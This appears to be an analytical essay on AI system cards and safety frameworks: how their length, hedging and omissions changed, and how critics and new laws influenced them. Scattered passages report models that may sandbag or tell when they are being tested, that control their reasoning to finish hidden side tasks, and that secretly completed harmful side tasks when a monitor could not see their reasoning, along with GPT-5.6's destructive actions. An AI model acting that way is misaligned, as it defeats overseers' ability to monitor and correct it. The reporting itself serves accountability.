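| Catastrophic risks | 42 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests | 18 | 18 |
| Safety when acting for users | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Ordinary capabilities | 56 | 40 |
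| Appendices | 11 | 7 |

The length of the June alignment chapter seems justified. Anthropic used 36 of its pages to discuss how far readers could rely on the assessment, including whether Mythos 5 could tell that it was being tested and whether it might deliberately do badly on a test. Other pages will interest very few readers, such as the list at the end of each card of websites that Anthropic blocked while the model took Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

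Alignment accounts for 70 of the 105 pages that Anthropic cut. The analysis of the model's inner workings and the discussion of the assessment's reliability shrank from 56 pages to about 15. A critic could call these cuts defensive, because those pages helped readers decide how much to trust the rest. But Anthropic kept some unwelcome conclusions. In the September summary, it reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the best of its tested models at controlling its written reasoning and at finishing hidden side tasks. It took this as weak evidence that the model "may be harder to monitor". It also added a subsection on the blind spots of its automated behaviour tests.

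Judged by length alone, the September card could pass for either the less defensive of the two or the less open.

A long card also hides less than one might expect, as the quick discovery of Fable 5's hidden safeguard showed. Length is a bigger problem for a buyer reading alone on a deadline than for many critics who divide up the work and search for keywords.

Short documents can be just as misleading. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 is brief because it refers readers to the Claude 4 card for methods and threat models. OpenAI spreads its reporting even more widely, and four of the eight recent documents on its *Deployment safety* page in late 2026 were addenda or updates to earlier cards. A fair comparison of length would include everything a reader needs to understand one model.

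### How to count hedges

STREAM and the transparency index both check whether a developer has disclosed particular information, but neither counts how many of a card's conclusions are hedged. A study of online tools that businesses use to find out their duties under the EU's AI Act suggests a way to count them. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) described six imaginary AI systems to eight of these tools and collected the 48 resulting reports.

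The reports often used uncertain or conditional language, and their recommendations tended to repeat a legal duty without specifying who should do what. Tao and colleagues assessed these faults separately, as problems of determinacy and actionability. The distinction would be useful for system cards too, because how confident a sentence sounds doesn't determine how informative it is.

A study of system cards could work like this:

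1. Pick out every sentence that draws a conclusion about risk, and ignore descriptions of methods.
2. Mark the words that weaken each conclusion, such as "may", "likely" or "appears", and calculate the share of conclusions that contain one. A raw total would make long cards look evasive.
3. Note whether each qualification concerns a particular result and whether the developer gives a reason for it.
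4. Write down what observation would show the conclusion to be wrong.
5. Have two people do this independently and report how often they agree.

Counting hedging words would be misleading. In the first six pages of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns three times that scores for older models "may vary slightly" from those it published before. A word count would record three hedges, but these are the same useful caveat about one practice.

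The fourth step separates honest uncertainty from wording that nobody can test. The table applies this step to five claims from the summer of 2026.

| Claim | Card | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the models could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves | GPT-5.6 | A successful attack in the same tests |
| About 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break the harassment policy | GPT-5.6 | The rate measured after release |
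| GPT-5.6 Sol "meets our safety bar" on sexual content | GPT-5.6 | Unclear, because OpenAI gives no figure for the bar |
| Mythos 5 does not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise in biology | Fable 5 | Unclear, because Anthropic does not say how many forms matter |
| The risk of severe harm from misaligned models is "very low" | Fable 5 | Unclear, because Anthropic attaches no probability to the label |

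The harassment figure is openly an estimate, but anyone with the later data could check it. The claim about the safety bar is unhedged, and outsiders can't dispute it because they can't tell how large a rise would have failed. OpenAI had forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07%. Ranking the two claims by how few hedging words they contain would put the less checkable one first.

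A checkable forecast is only useful if somebody checks it. OpenAI makes its forecasts by having the new model answer the last message in old ChatGPT conversations and then grading the replies. When it tested this method on GPT-5.5, a model already in use, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But it did not test the forecasts it had published in the GPT-5.5 card, because it had since changed its method and the figures were no longer comparable. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it would make such a check a priority for future cards. The explanation is reasonable, but a developer that changed its method with every model would never have to test its published forecasts.

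### One risk claim in four cards

Anthropic rates the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe in each major card, so its wording is easy to follow over time.

| Date | Model | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
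| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with Fable 5, which it had rated "very low" |
| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

The comparisons with older models are more informative than the labels. Anthropic wrote in the Sonnet 5 card that the risk had risen, even though the label was still the lowest in use. The summary in its Opus 5 card relied on the rating of Fable 5, a more capable model. That is sensible if Opus 5 really is less capable, but any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

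In September, Anthropic explained that it had changed the label because recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This is a good example of honest uncertainty, because new evidence led to a worse rating and the company identified that evidence. Anthropic gets only limited credit for candour, since the incidents were already public and ignoring them would have looked strange. In November, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the company that the risk remained "low".

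The risk labels are still too vague to test. In the 11 June version of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic (2026) rated the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section, and neither passage defines the labels. Even a rough probability range would let readers judge whether an incident should change the rating.

Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2, the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, became less specific between June and September. In the June card, Anthropic called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and improve their chances of success, and that the model might already replace world-class experts "in a few areas". In the June summary, Anthropic warned that the model without its safeguards could significantly help such teams. In the September summary, it wrote only that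 it held its judgement "with some uncertainty".

The June wording is flawed because readers can't tell how many areas would add up to CB-2. But it does identify who might benefit and where the model was still weak, and the September summary omits both. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so it had not relaxed its precautions. The change fits the defensive account in one respect, because a general disclaimer replaced a specific admission. But there is no sign that critics had attacked the June admission, and the company may just have wanted a shorter summary.

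### The LAB-Bench warning

Anthropic used LAB-Bench, a set of tests of biology research skills, as a rule-out test, meaning that a low enough score would help show that a model lacked dangerous abilities. According to AI Lab Watch, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the test was saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold but did not repeat or mention the earlier warning.

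This omission could easily mislead. Someone who read only the later card would find a score below the threshold reassuring, although Anthropic had recently said the test could not provide that reassurance. The omission mattered most for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stronger protections it applied to Opus 4. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a revised test or a decision to give the result little weight. Stein-Perlman accepted that some unexplained choices of this kind might be justified.

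A checklist would not have caught the missing warning, because a reader has to remember the previous card to notice that the warning is gone. Reed and colleagues found that part of LAB-Bench was the best-reported biology test in the Claude Opus 4 card, but they judged how well Anthropic described the test in that card.

But the case is weak evidence for the defensive account. Stein-Perlman published his criticism after both cards came out, so it can't have prompted the omission, and he didn't cite any earlier criticism that might have made Anthropic regret its warning. Carelessness would explain the omission about as well. A different person may have written the biology section, or the same person may have started from a fresh template.

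OpenAI handled a similar change better in the GPT-5.6 card. Two familiar categories, "harassment" and "violence", are missing from its main table of safety results, but OpenAI explained in a note below the table that it had merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" to "gore".

### Telling an omission from a move

Material that disappears from a card may be in another chapter, an earlier card or a separate report. Because Anthropic's risk reports cover all its models, the company could move a general account of security measures from a card to a risk report without losing information. If a new model's score on a dangerous-capability test appears in neither document, Anthropic has left it out.

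Several checks help with less obvious cases:

- **Does the card say where to look?** OpenAI referred readers of its August update to the original GPT-5.6 card for details of the safeguards. That is a move, and an easy one to follow.
- **Is the new version as detailed?** A company may reduce twenty pages of results to a paragraph when it moves them. The August risk report that Anthropic linked to in its September card was a redacted version, so readers may find less there than they expect.
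- **Does the result still have the same job?** In the June 2026 card, the headings that name LAB-Bench are in the chapter on ordinary capabilities. A score listed there tells readers how useful the model is to biologists, and they may not think of it as evidence about weapons.
- **Did the test take place?** A developer can't report results that don't exist, but it can say that it didn't run a test it had run before.

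The UK AI Security Institute's absence from one card's headings shows how hard omissions are to interpret. Four headings in the June card name the institute, for tests of hacking ability, safeguards, alignment and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, but no heading in the September card for Fable 5.1 does. The absence lasted for one model, since Mowshowitz's review of the November card for Fable 5.2 includes a section on the institute's testing. That makes it less likely that Anthropic had dropped an awkward critic. The institute may not have had time to test Fable 5.1, but Anthropic did not explain the absence.

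Anthropic also warned in June that it might write less about whether a model had crossed a threshold if it had already put the necessary protections in place, since the answer would no longer affect what the company does. Outsiders may still want the analysis because they use it to judge whether the company applies its thresholds consistently.

### Silent revisions of safety frameworks

Omissions are easier to measure in safety frameworks than in cards, because each new version of a framework replaces the last one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments through them. The paper counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer had to disclose or what followed from a result.

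Zhu then read the changelog, announcement or other account that the developer had published about each revision, and asked whether a reader would learn of each change from that account alone. There were three possible answers:

- The developer announced the change if it identified the commitment and the direction in which it had moved.
- It partly announced the change if it named the commitment or the general type, but not what had happened to it. A line saying that procedural commitments had changed would be an example.
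- The change was silent if the account did not point to it at all.

xAI made four of the twelve revisions and published no account of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The silent share is 64% (252 changes) on the strict measure, which includes both groups, and 30% on the lenient measure, which includes only the 118.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
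|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Developers were also more likely to stay silent about changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. On the strict measure, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened one. The same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

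In its threshold for AI research, Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The company removed the number while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. In the next version of the document, it kept only a clause that left such testing to its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the removal.

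Longer explanations did not help much. Developers left changes unmentioned less often when they listed more separate changes, although eight revisions are too few for a precise estimate. The surest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Zhu checked one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, two of which a reader would otherwise have missed on the strict measure.

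Zhu considers two explanations from research on organizations. The first is that people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make and may overlook others. This would explain omissions, but not why weakened commitments are omitted more often than strengthened ones. The second, which fits the results better, is that organizations advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

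The exact percentages depend heavily on judgement. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict figure fell to 49% and the lenient one to 20%. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample, but their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was between announced and partly announced, so the lenient figure is safer to quote. The difference between weakened and strengthened commitments is also more reliable than the size of either figure.

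Zhu excluded system cards from the study because each one describes a single point in time, so the 64% figure doesn't show how much of their cards developers silently change. Zhu also did not record which commitments critics had attacked, so the study can't show whether outside scrutiny made developers quieter.

The method could, however, be adapted to trace each test and risk conclusion from one card to the next and check whether the developer mentioned each change or removal. The removal of the LAB-Bench warning would count as silent, and OpenAI's merging of "harassment" into "hate" as announced. A researcher who also dated the public criticism of each item could distinguish defensive cuts from ordinary ones much better than with page counts or lists of hedging words.

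### Matching a card to the model in use

Even a complete card becomes much less useful if the developer later changes the model. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that its new scores for older models might not match their original cards because it was "continually iterating on our models".

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines whether outsiders can detect silent changes to an AI system, meaning changes that materially affect how it behaves and that the developer does not disclose. The developer might retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt, adjust a safety classifier or send some requests to a different model, all under the same product name.

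They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The average was 16.4. OpenAI had the highest total with 23, Anthropic had 20, Google 18, xAI 15 and Meta 8. The individual practices are more revealing than the totals:

| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or numbered versions of their models | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
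| Publish safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Document how customers can stay on one exact version | 5 |
| List which exact version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| Let an outsider match a model's response to the safety evaluation of that exact version | 0 |

DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while replacing the underlying model several times. A customer who found a safety evaluation from the first year would be wrong to assume that it still applied. DeepSeek recorded the upgrades in its changelog, but the customer would have to know to look there.

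Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and the appendices of system cards for a counterexample to the zero in the last row. One of them did the scoring, and the other then checked whether the evidence supported it. They examined only what outsiders can see, so they did not show that any company is running a model that differs from its card, but they argue that nobody outside could tell if one were. Independent testing could fill part of the gap, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

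The scorecard covers a single period, so it can't show whether disclosure has improved or declined under criticism. After the complaint about o1, OpenAI began to name the checkpoints it had tested, but the scorecard shows that users still can't confirm that the same version is answering them.

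## Law, competition and stronger models as other causes

Some of the changes described so far could have happened without outside scrutiny. California, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules on how developers report risks. Models have become more dangerous, which gives developers more to test. Companies also use system cards to sell their products. These causes would not all produce the same changes, so they can be checked against the cards.

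### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework. A system card containing this information counts as a transparency report.

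"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

SB 53 does not require outside testing. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using outsiders, then disclose how far they were involved, so it could apparently comply by reporting that nobody was. The frameworks also leave developers plenty of discretion. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic promising evaluations by external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI promising them "when available and feasible".

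The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and companies sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the EU regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of their safety framework, and explain in a changelog how and why they updated it.

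BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that signatories send the AI Office a Model Report before release. Charnock and colleagues quote a further duty, which goes well beyond California's rule, to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations".

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, as WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported. Much of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53, including the rule that developers can make the required disclosures in a system card. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer complies. The company pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company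 must publish the audit report, with any permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report on a model | Public transparency report | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report with machine-readable summaries |
| Deadline | By deployment | Before the model goes on the market | By deployment |
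| Outside assessment | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Have independent evaluators test the model | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Audits from 1 January 2028; transparency reports unclear |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It also says that publishing model documentation is recommended.

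It is unclear when Illinois will start requiring transparency reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the passage on the reports gives no later date. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, puts the reports in 2028. That may be the more practical reading for large developers, because their summaries must follow a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028.

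### Matching the duties to the cards

| Change | When it appeared | Related duty | How well the law explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI names the versions of o1 it tested | December 2024 | None in force | Not at all |
| Google publishes a card with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | AI Act duties began the next day | Partly |
| Google names its outside testers | November 2025 | EU duty to use evaluators; SB 53 was weeks away | Partly |
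| OpenAI publishes a new card for an update to GPT-5.6 | August 2026 | SB 53 covers substantially modified models | Well |
| OpenAI gives numerical thresholds for its biology tests | September 2026 | None in either state law | Poorly |

OpenAI refused to write a system card for GPT-4.1 but published one for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6. The law may explain the difference, because SB 53 required a report if the update was a substantial modification.

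SB 53 also rules out most of the excuses companies used in 2025. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", but under the act, making a model available to a third party for use counts as deploying it, whatever the company calls the release. The act excepts access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, though a company would struggle to apply that exception to a free public release. OpenAI had argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because other models performed better. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so that argument would no longer help.

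Anthropic's treatment of outside evaluators also shows legal influence. Anthropic presents these evaluators as part of its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Zhu found that the framework's promise to justify changes within thirty days follows SB 53 almost word for word. Such closely shared wording is strong evidence that the law shaped the document, and critics can rarely point to comparable evidence that they caused a change.

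Other changes came too early for these laws to explain. OpenAI listed the tested versions of o1 in December 2024, weeks before SB 53 was introduced. In May 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill and the EU code was still a draft, Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4.

Google's case is harder to judge because it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with a card five months before SB 53 took effect, but only one day before the AI Act's duties began. The research centre CSET dates the final code to 10 July, so Google's staff were presumably already preparing for it. The code's Model Report goes to a regulator, and Google did not need a public card by 1 August to satisfy the code. Still, the coming EU rules could have encouraged Google to finish its safety paperwork before release, so the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro are not the only plausible explanation.

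### Details that no state law requires

Large parts of the longest cards have nothing to do with SB 53. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 has 90 pages on model welfare and ordinary capabilities alone, and SB 53 requires only summaries even on catastrophic risk. New rules accounted for most of the growth in American companies' annual reports, but SB 53 can't explain the length of a card like this one.

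Neither state law requires the details that Stein-Perlman asked for and the STREAM checklist includes, such as human scores, sample questions, the number of attempts, or the result that would overturn a conclusion. Committee amendments to California's SB 53, as described by the State Assembly, would have made developers include capability thresholds in transparency reports and disclose when a model exceeded them. The final act requires only a description of how the company sets thresholds, and only in its safety framework. Compliance with SB 53 is therefore a poor explanation for the numerical cutoffs that OpenAI published for Astra a year later.

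The EU code is harder to rule out as a cause. BCLP says the Model Report describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced risks. A company that has already prepared this description for the AI Office can reuse some of it in its card with little extra work.

OpenAI also met the critics' requests unevenly, perhaps because some disclosures take more effort than others. On this view, critics can influence which easy improvements a company makes, such as printing human scores, but have much less influence over harder ones, such as describing elicitation in full. OpenAI's unpublished threshold for its internal debugging test doesn't fit this explanation as well, because a threshold would be easy to publish.

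### Different cards under the same law

Companies' cards did not become similar in 2026, as they should have if SB 53 largely determined what companies write. Anthropic's June card was four times as long as OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash relied on results from an older model, and SpaceXAI published its Grok 4.5 card six days late. Google may not have used enough computing power on Flash for the act to apply, but the other companies differ enough to support the point without it.

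Safety frameworks vary in the same way. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most of its revisions, while xAI has explained none of its own. Some of those revisions came before the legal duty to explain them, so the comparison is better evidence of the companies' habits than of their compliance. Both the EU and California now require an explanation when a framework changes, but Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment.

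The penalties are also small. Illinois caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be fined, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A company might publish a card on time to avoid a fine that size, but it would not reveal a valuable secret.

SB 53 could encourage defensive writing because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A cautious lawyer might prefer "low" to a probability that someone could later show to be wrong. But developers were hedging long before the act, as the caveats in OpenAI's GPT-4 card show.

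Some legally required information never reaches the public. Large developers send California regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. When a developer redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. But a company writing a summary can easily avoid this rule by leaving out a result instead of redacting it.

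### How critics and companies shaped the laws

Even where the law caused a change in system cards, outsiders may have influenced that change by helping to shape the law. A California Legislature bill analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project, as the sources of SB 53. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the act also adopted key elements of a report by a state working group of experts.

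At least one critic of the cards helped draft the EU code. Anka Reuel, whom Samwald and colleagues list as a vice-chair of one of the working groups, also helped write *Audit Cards*, the critical study of evaluation reports. The chairs took feedback from AI companies as well as civil society and independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

Companies' existing practice gave legislators a model to follow. According to SB 53, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently enough. European drafters could also draw on existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading companies were already doing or had promised to do.

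The California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations also opposed an earlier version of SB 53 unless legislators amended it. According to a later analysis by the California State Assembly, to meet such objections the sponsors dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Illinois legislators then passed a bill that included audits, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. California, New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard.

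Criticism could therefore have influenced the cards through legislation. However, lobbying for a bill is different from criticizing a card, and the bill analysis cites no complaint about a particular card as a cause of SB 53. This indirect influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that Anthropic changed the Fable 5 safeguard because of a public backlash.

Developers may also act before a law applies. The Illinois bill is unlikely to have had this effect before summer 2026, because LegiScan records no progress on it between April 2025 and May 2026. California's and the EU's rules were much easier to anticipate. The evidence that a company is anticipating a law is strongest when it adopts a requirement found only in that pending law. For example, if developers began adding machine-readable risk summaries to their cards now, the Illinois bill would be the obvious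 reason.

### New dangers and new tests

A developer has little reason to test for an ability that no model is close to having. Once a model begins to show that ability, the developer needs a test, a threshold and a few pages to explain the result. Later models may score too high for the test to be useful, and the developer then has to write a harder one. For example, the Astra card includes OpenAI's new biology tests for its Critical threshold, which were not needed in the o3 card.

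*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier models also create new kinds of risk, while most standards for managing AI risk were designed for narrower systems. Once models could recognize that they were being tested, developers had good reason to discuss how far to trust the results, whether or not a critic had asked.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 in October, so the same laws were in force and the same critics were active. But Anthropic gathered less evidence on Haiku, the less capable model. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had used only automated tests of Haiku's ability to help with known biological and chemical weapons, without human experts or participants, "because Haiku 5.5 is not at the frontier".

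Anthropic kept the alignment tests, reasoning that a less capable model can still behave in unintended ways. In one test, when the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 secretly completed a harmful side task 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

The comparison is imperfect because critics also pay less attention to small models. But Anthropic gave capability as its reason, and that makes sense, since experts' time is expensive and more capable models had already fallen short of the higher threshold.

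Capability explains less about how clearly a company presents its results. A stronger model gave OpenAI a reason to use harder virology questions, but not to tell readers that its threshold came from the 78th-percentile expert. Stronger models don't always have longer cards, either. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 was a third shorter than the one for Fable 5.

More capable models also attract more critics. Cards would therefore tend to get longer as criticism increased even if developers ignored the critics, which is one reason to rely on specific requests rather than the general trend.

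### What a detailed card gains and costs a developer

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that different readers want different things from a company's disclosures. Both have ties to Partnership on AI, which recommends what companies should disclose. Benchmark scores may help customers and researchers but mean little to most investors or policymakers. Investors want to know about financial risks, and governments need information for making and enforcing rules.

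A detailed card can help a company with all of these readers, especially business customers who have to decide whether a model is safe to use. But it takes staff time to write, can delay a launch, gives competitors and attackers useful information, and includes admissions that journalists can quote.

The desire to sell models explains some parts of the cards very well, such as SpaceXAI's promise never to secretly downgrade its model. The chapter on ordinary capabilities in Anthropic's cards also has an obvious commercial use. But Anthropic shortened that chapter in September along with much of its safety reporting, so it was not simply cutting safety material to make room for advertising.

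Commercial motives less easily explain why developers publish unwelcome results, though these results can also have commercial value. For example, a business needs to know about the destructive actions that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 before letting the model work unsupervised. Here the commercial explanation largely overlaps with the view that developers are responding to outside scrutiny, because a customer who asks for better safety evidence is also an outside reader.

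Competition can also weaken what a company promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Axios notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel shares many of those concerns, but anyone can check the changes in the published frameworks. A company can weaken its commitments even as its system cards describe the dangers more fully.

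### What developers say about their reasons

AI companies usually say they write their cards to be useful. Google said it had added information to the Gemini 3 Pro card to help people who build on its models, and SpaceXAI said its cards were mainly meant to describe what its models can do. Some companies told the Foundation Model Transparency Index that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. These explanations are plausible, but they also make the companies look good. Helping developers is a more flattering reason for Google to expand a card than responding to sixty lawmakers who had accused it of breaking a promise.

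Statements that earn a company less credit are somewhat more convincing. Anthropic tied its outside evaluators to a document about legal compliance, when it could have presented them purely as a sign of its commitment to safety. It also disclosed that it gave Haiku 5.5 less biological testing than its stronger models. Both statements still benefit Anthropic somewhat, since the first reassures regulators and the second justifies a cheaper set of tests.

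Anthropic's apology over Fable 5's hidden safeguard is the clearest admission that outside criticism changed what a developer did. The company had already lost the public argument, so it had little to gain from denying the connection. Companies rarely explain small improvements to a table or a footnote, because they have much less reason to.

Critics also have an interest in claiming influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, after showing little interest at first. But answering a survey doesn't show that a company wrote its system card differently. An account from the employees who drafted a card, naming the complaint that made them change it, would be much better evidence.
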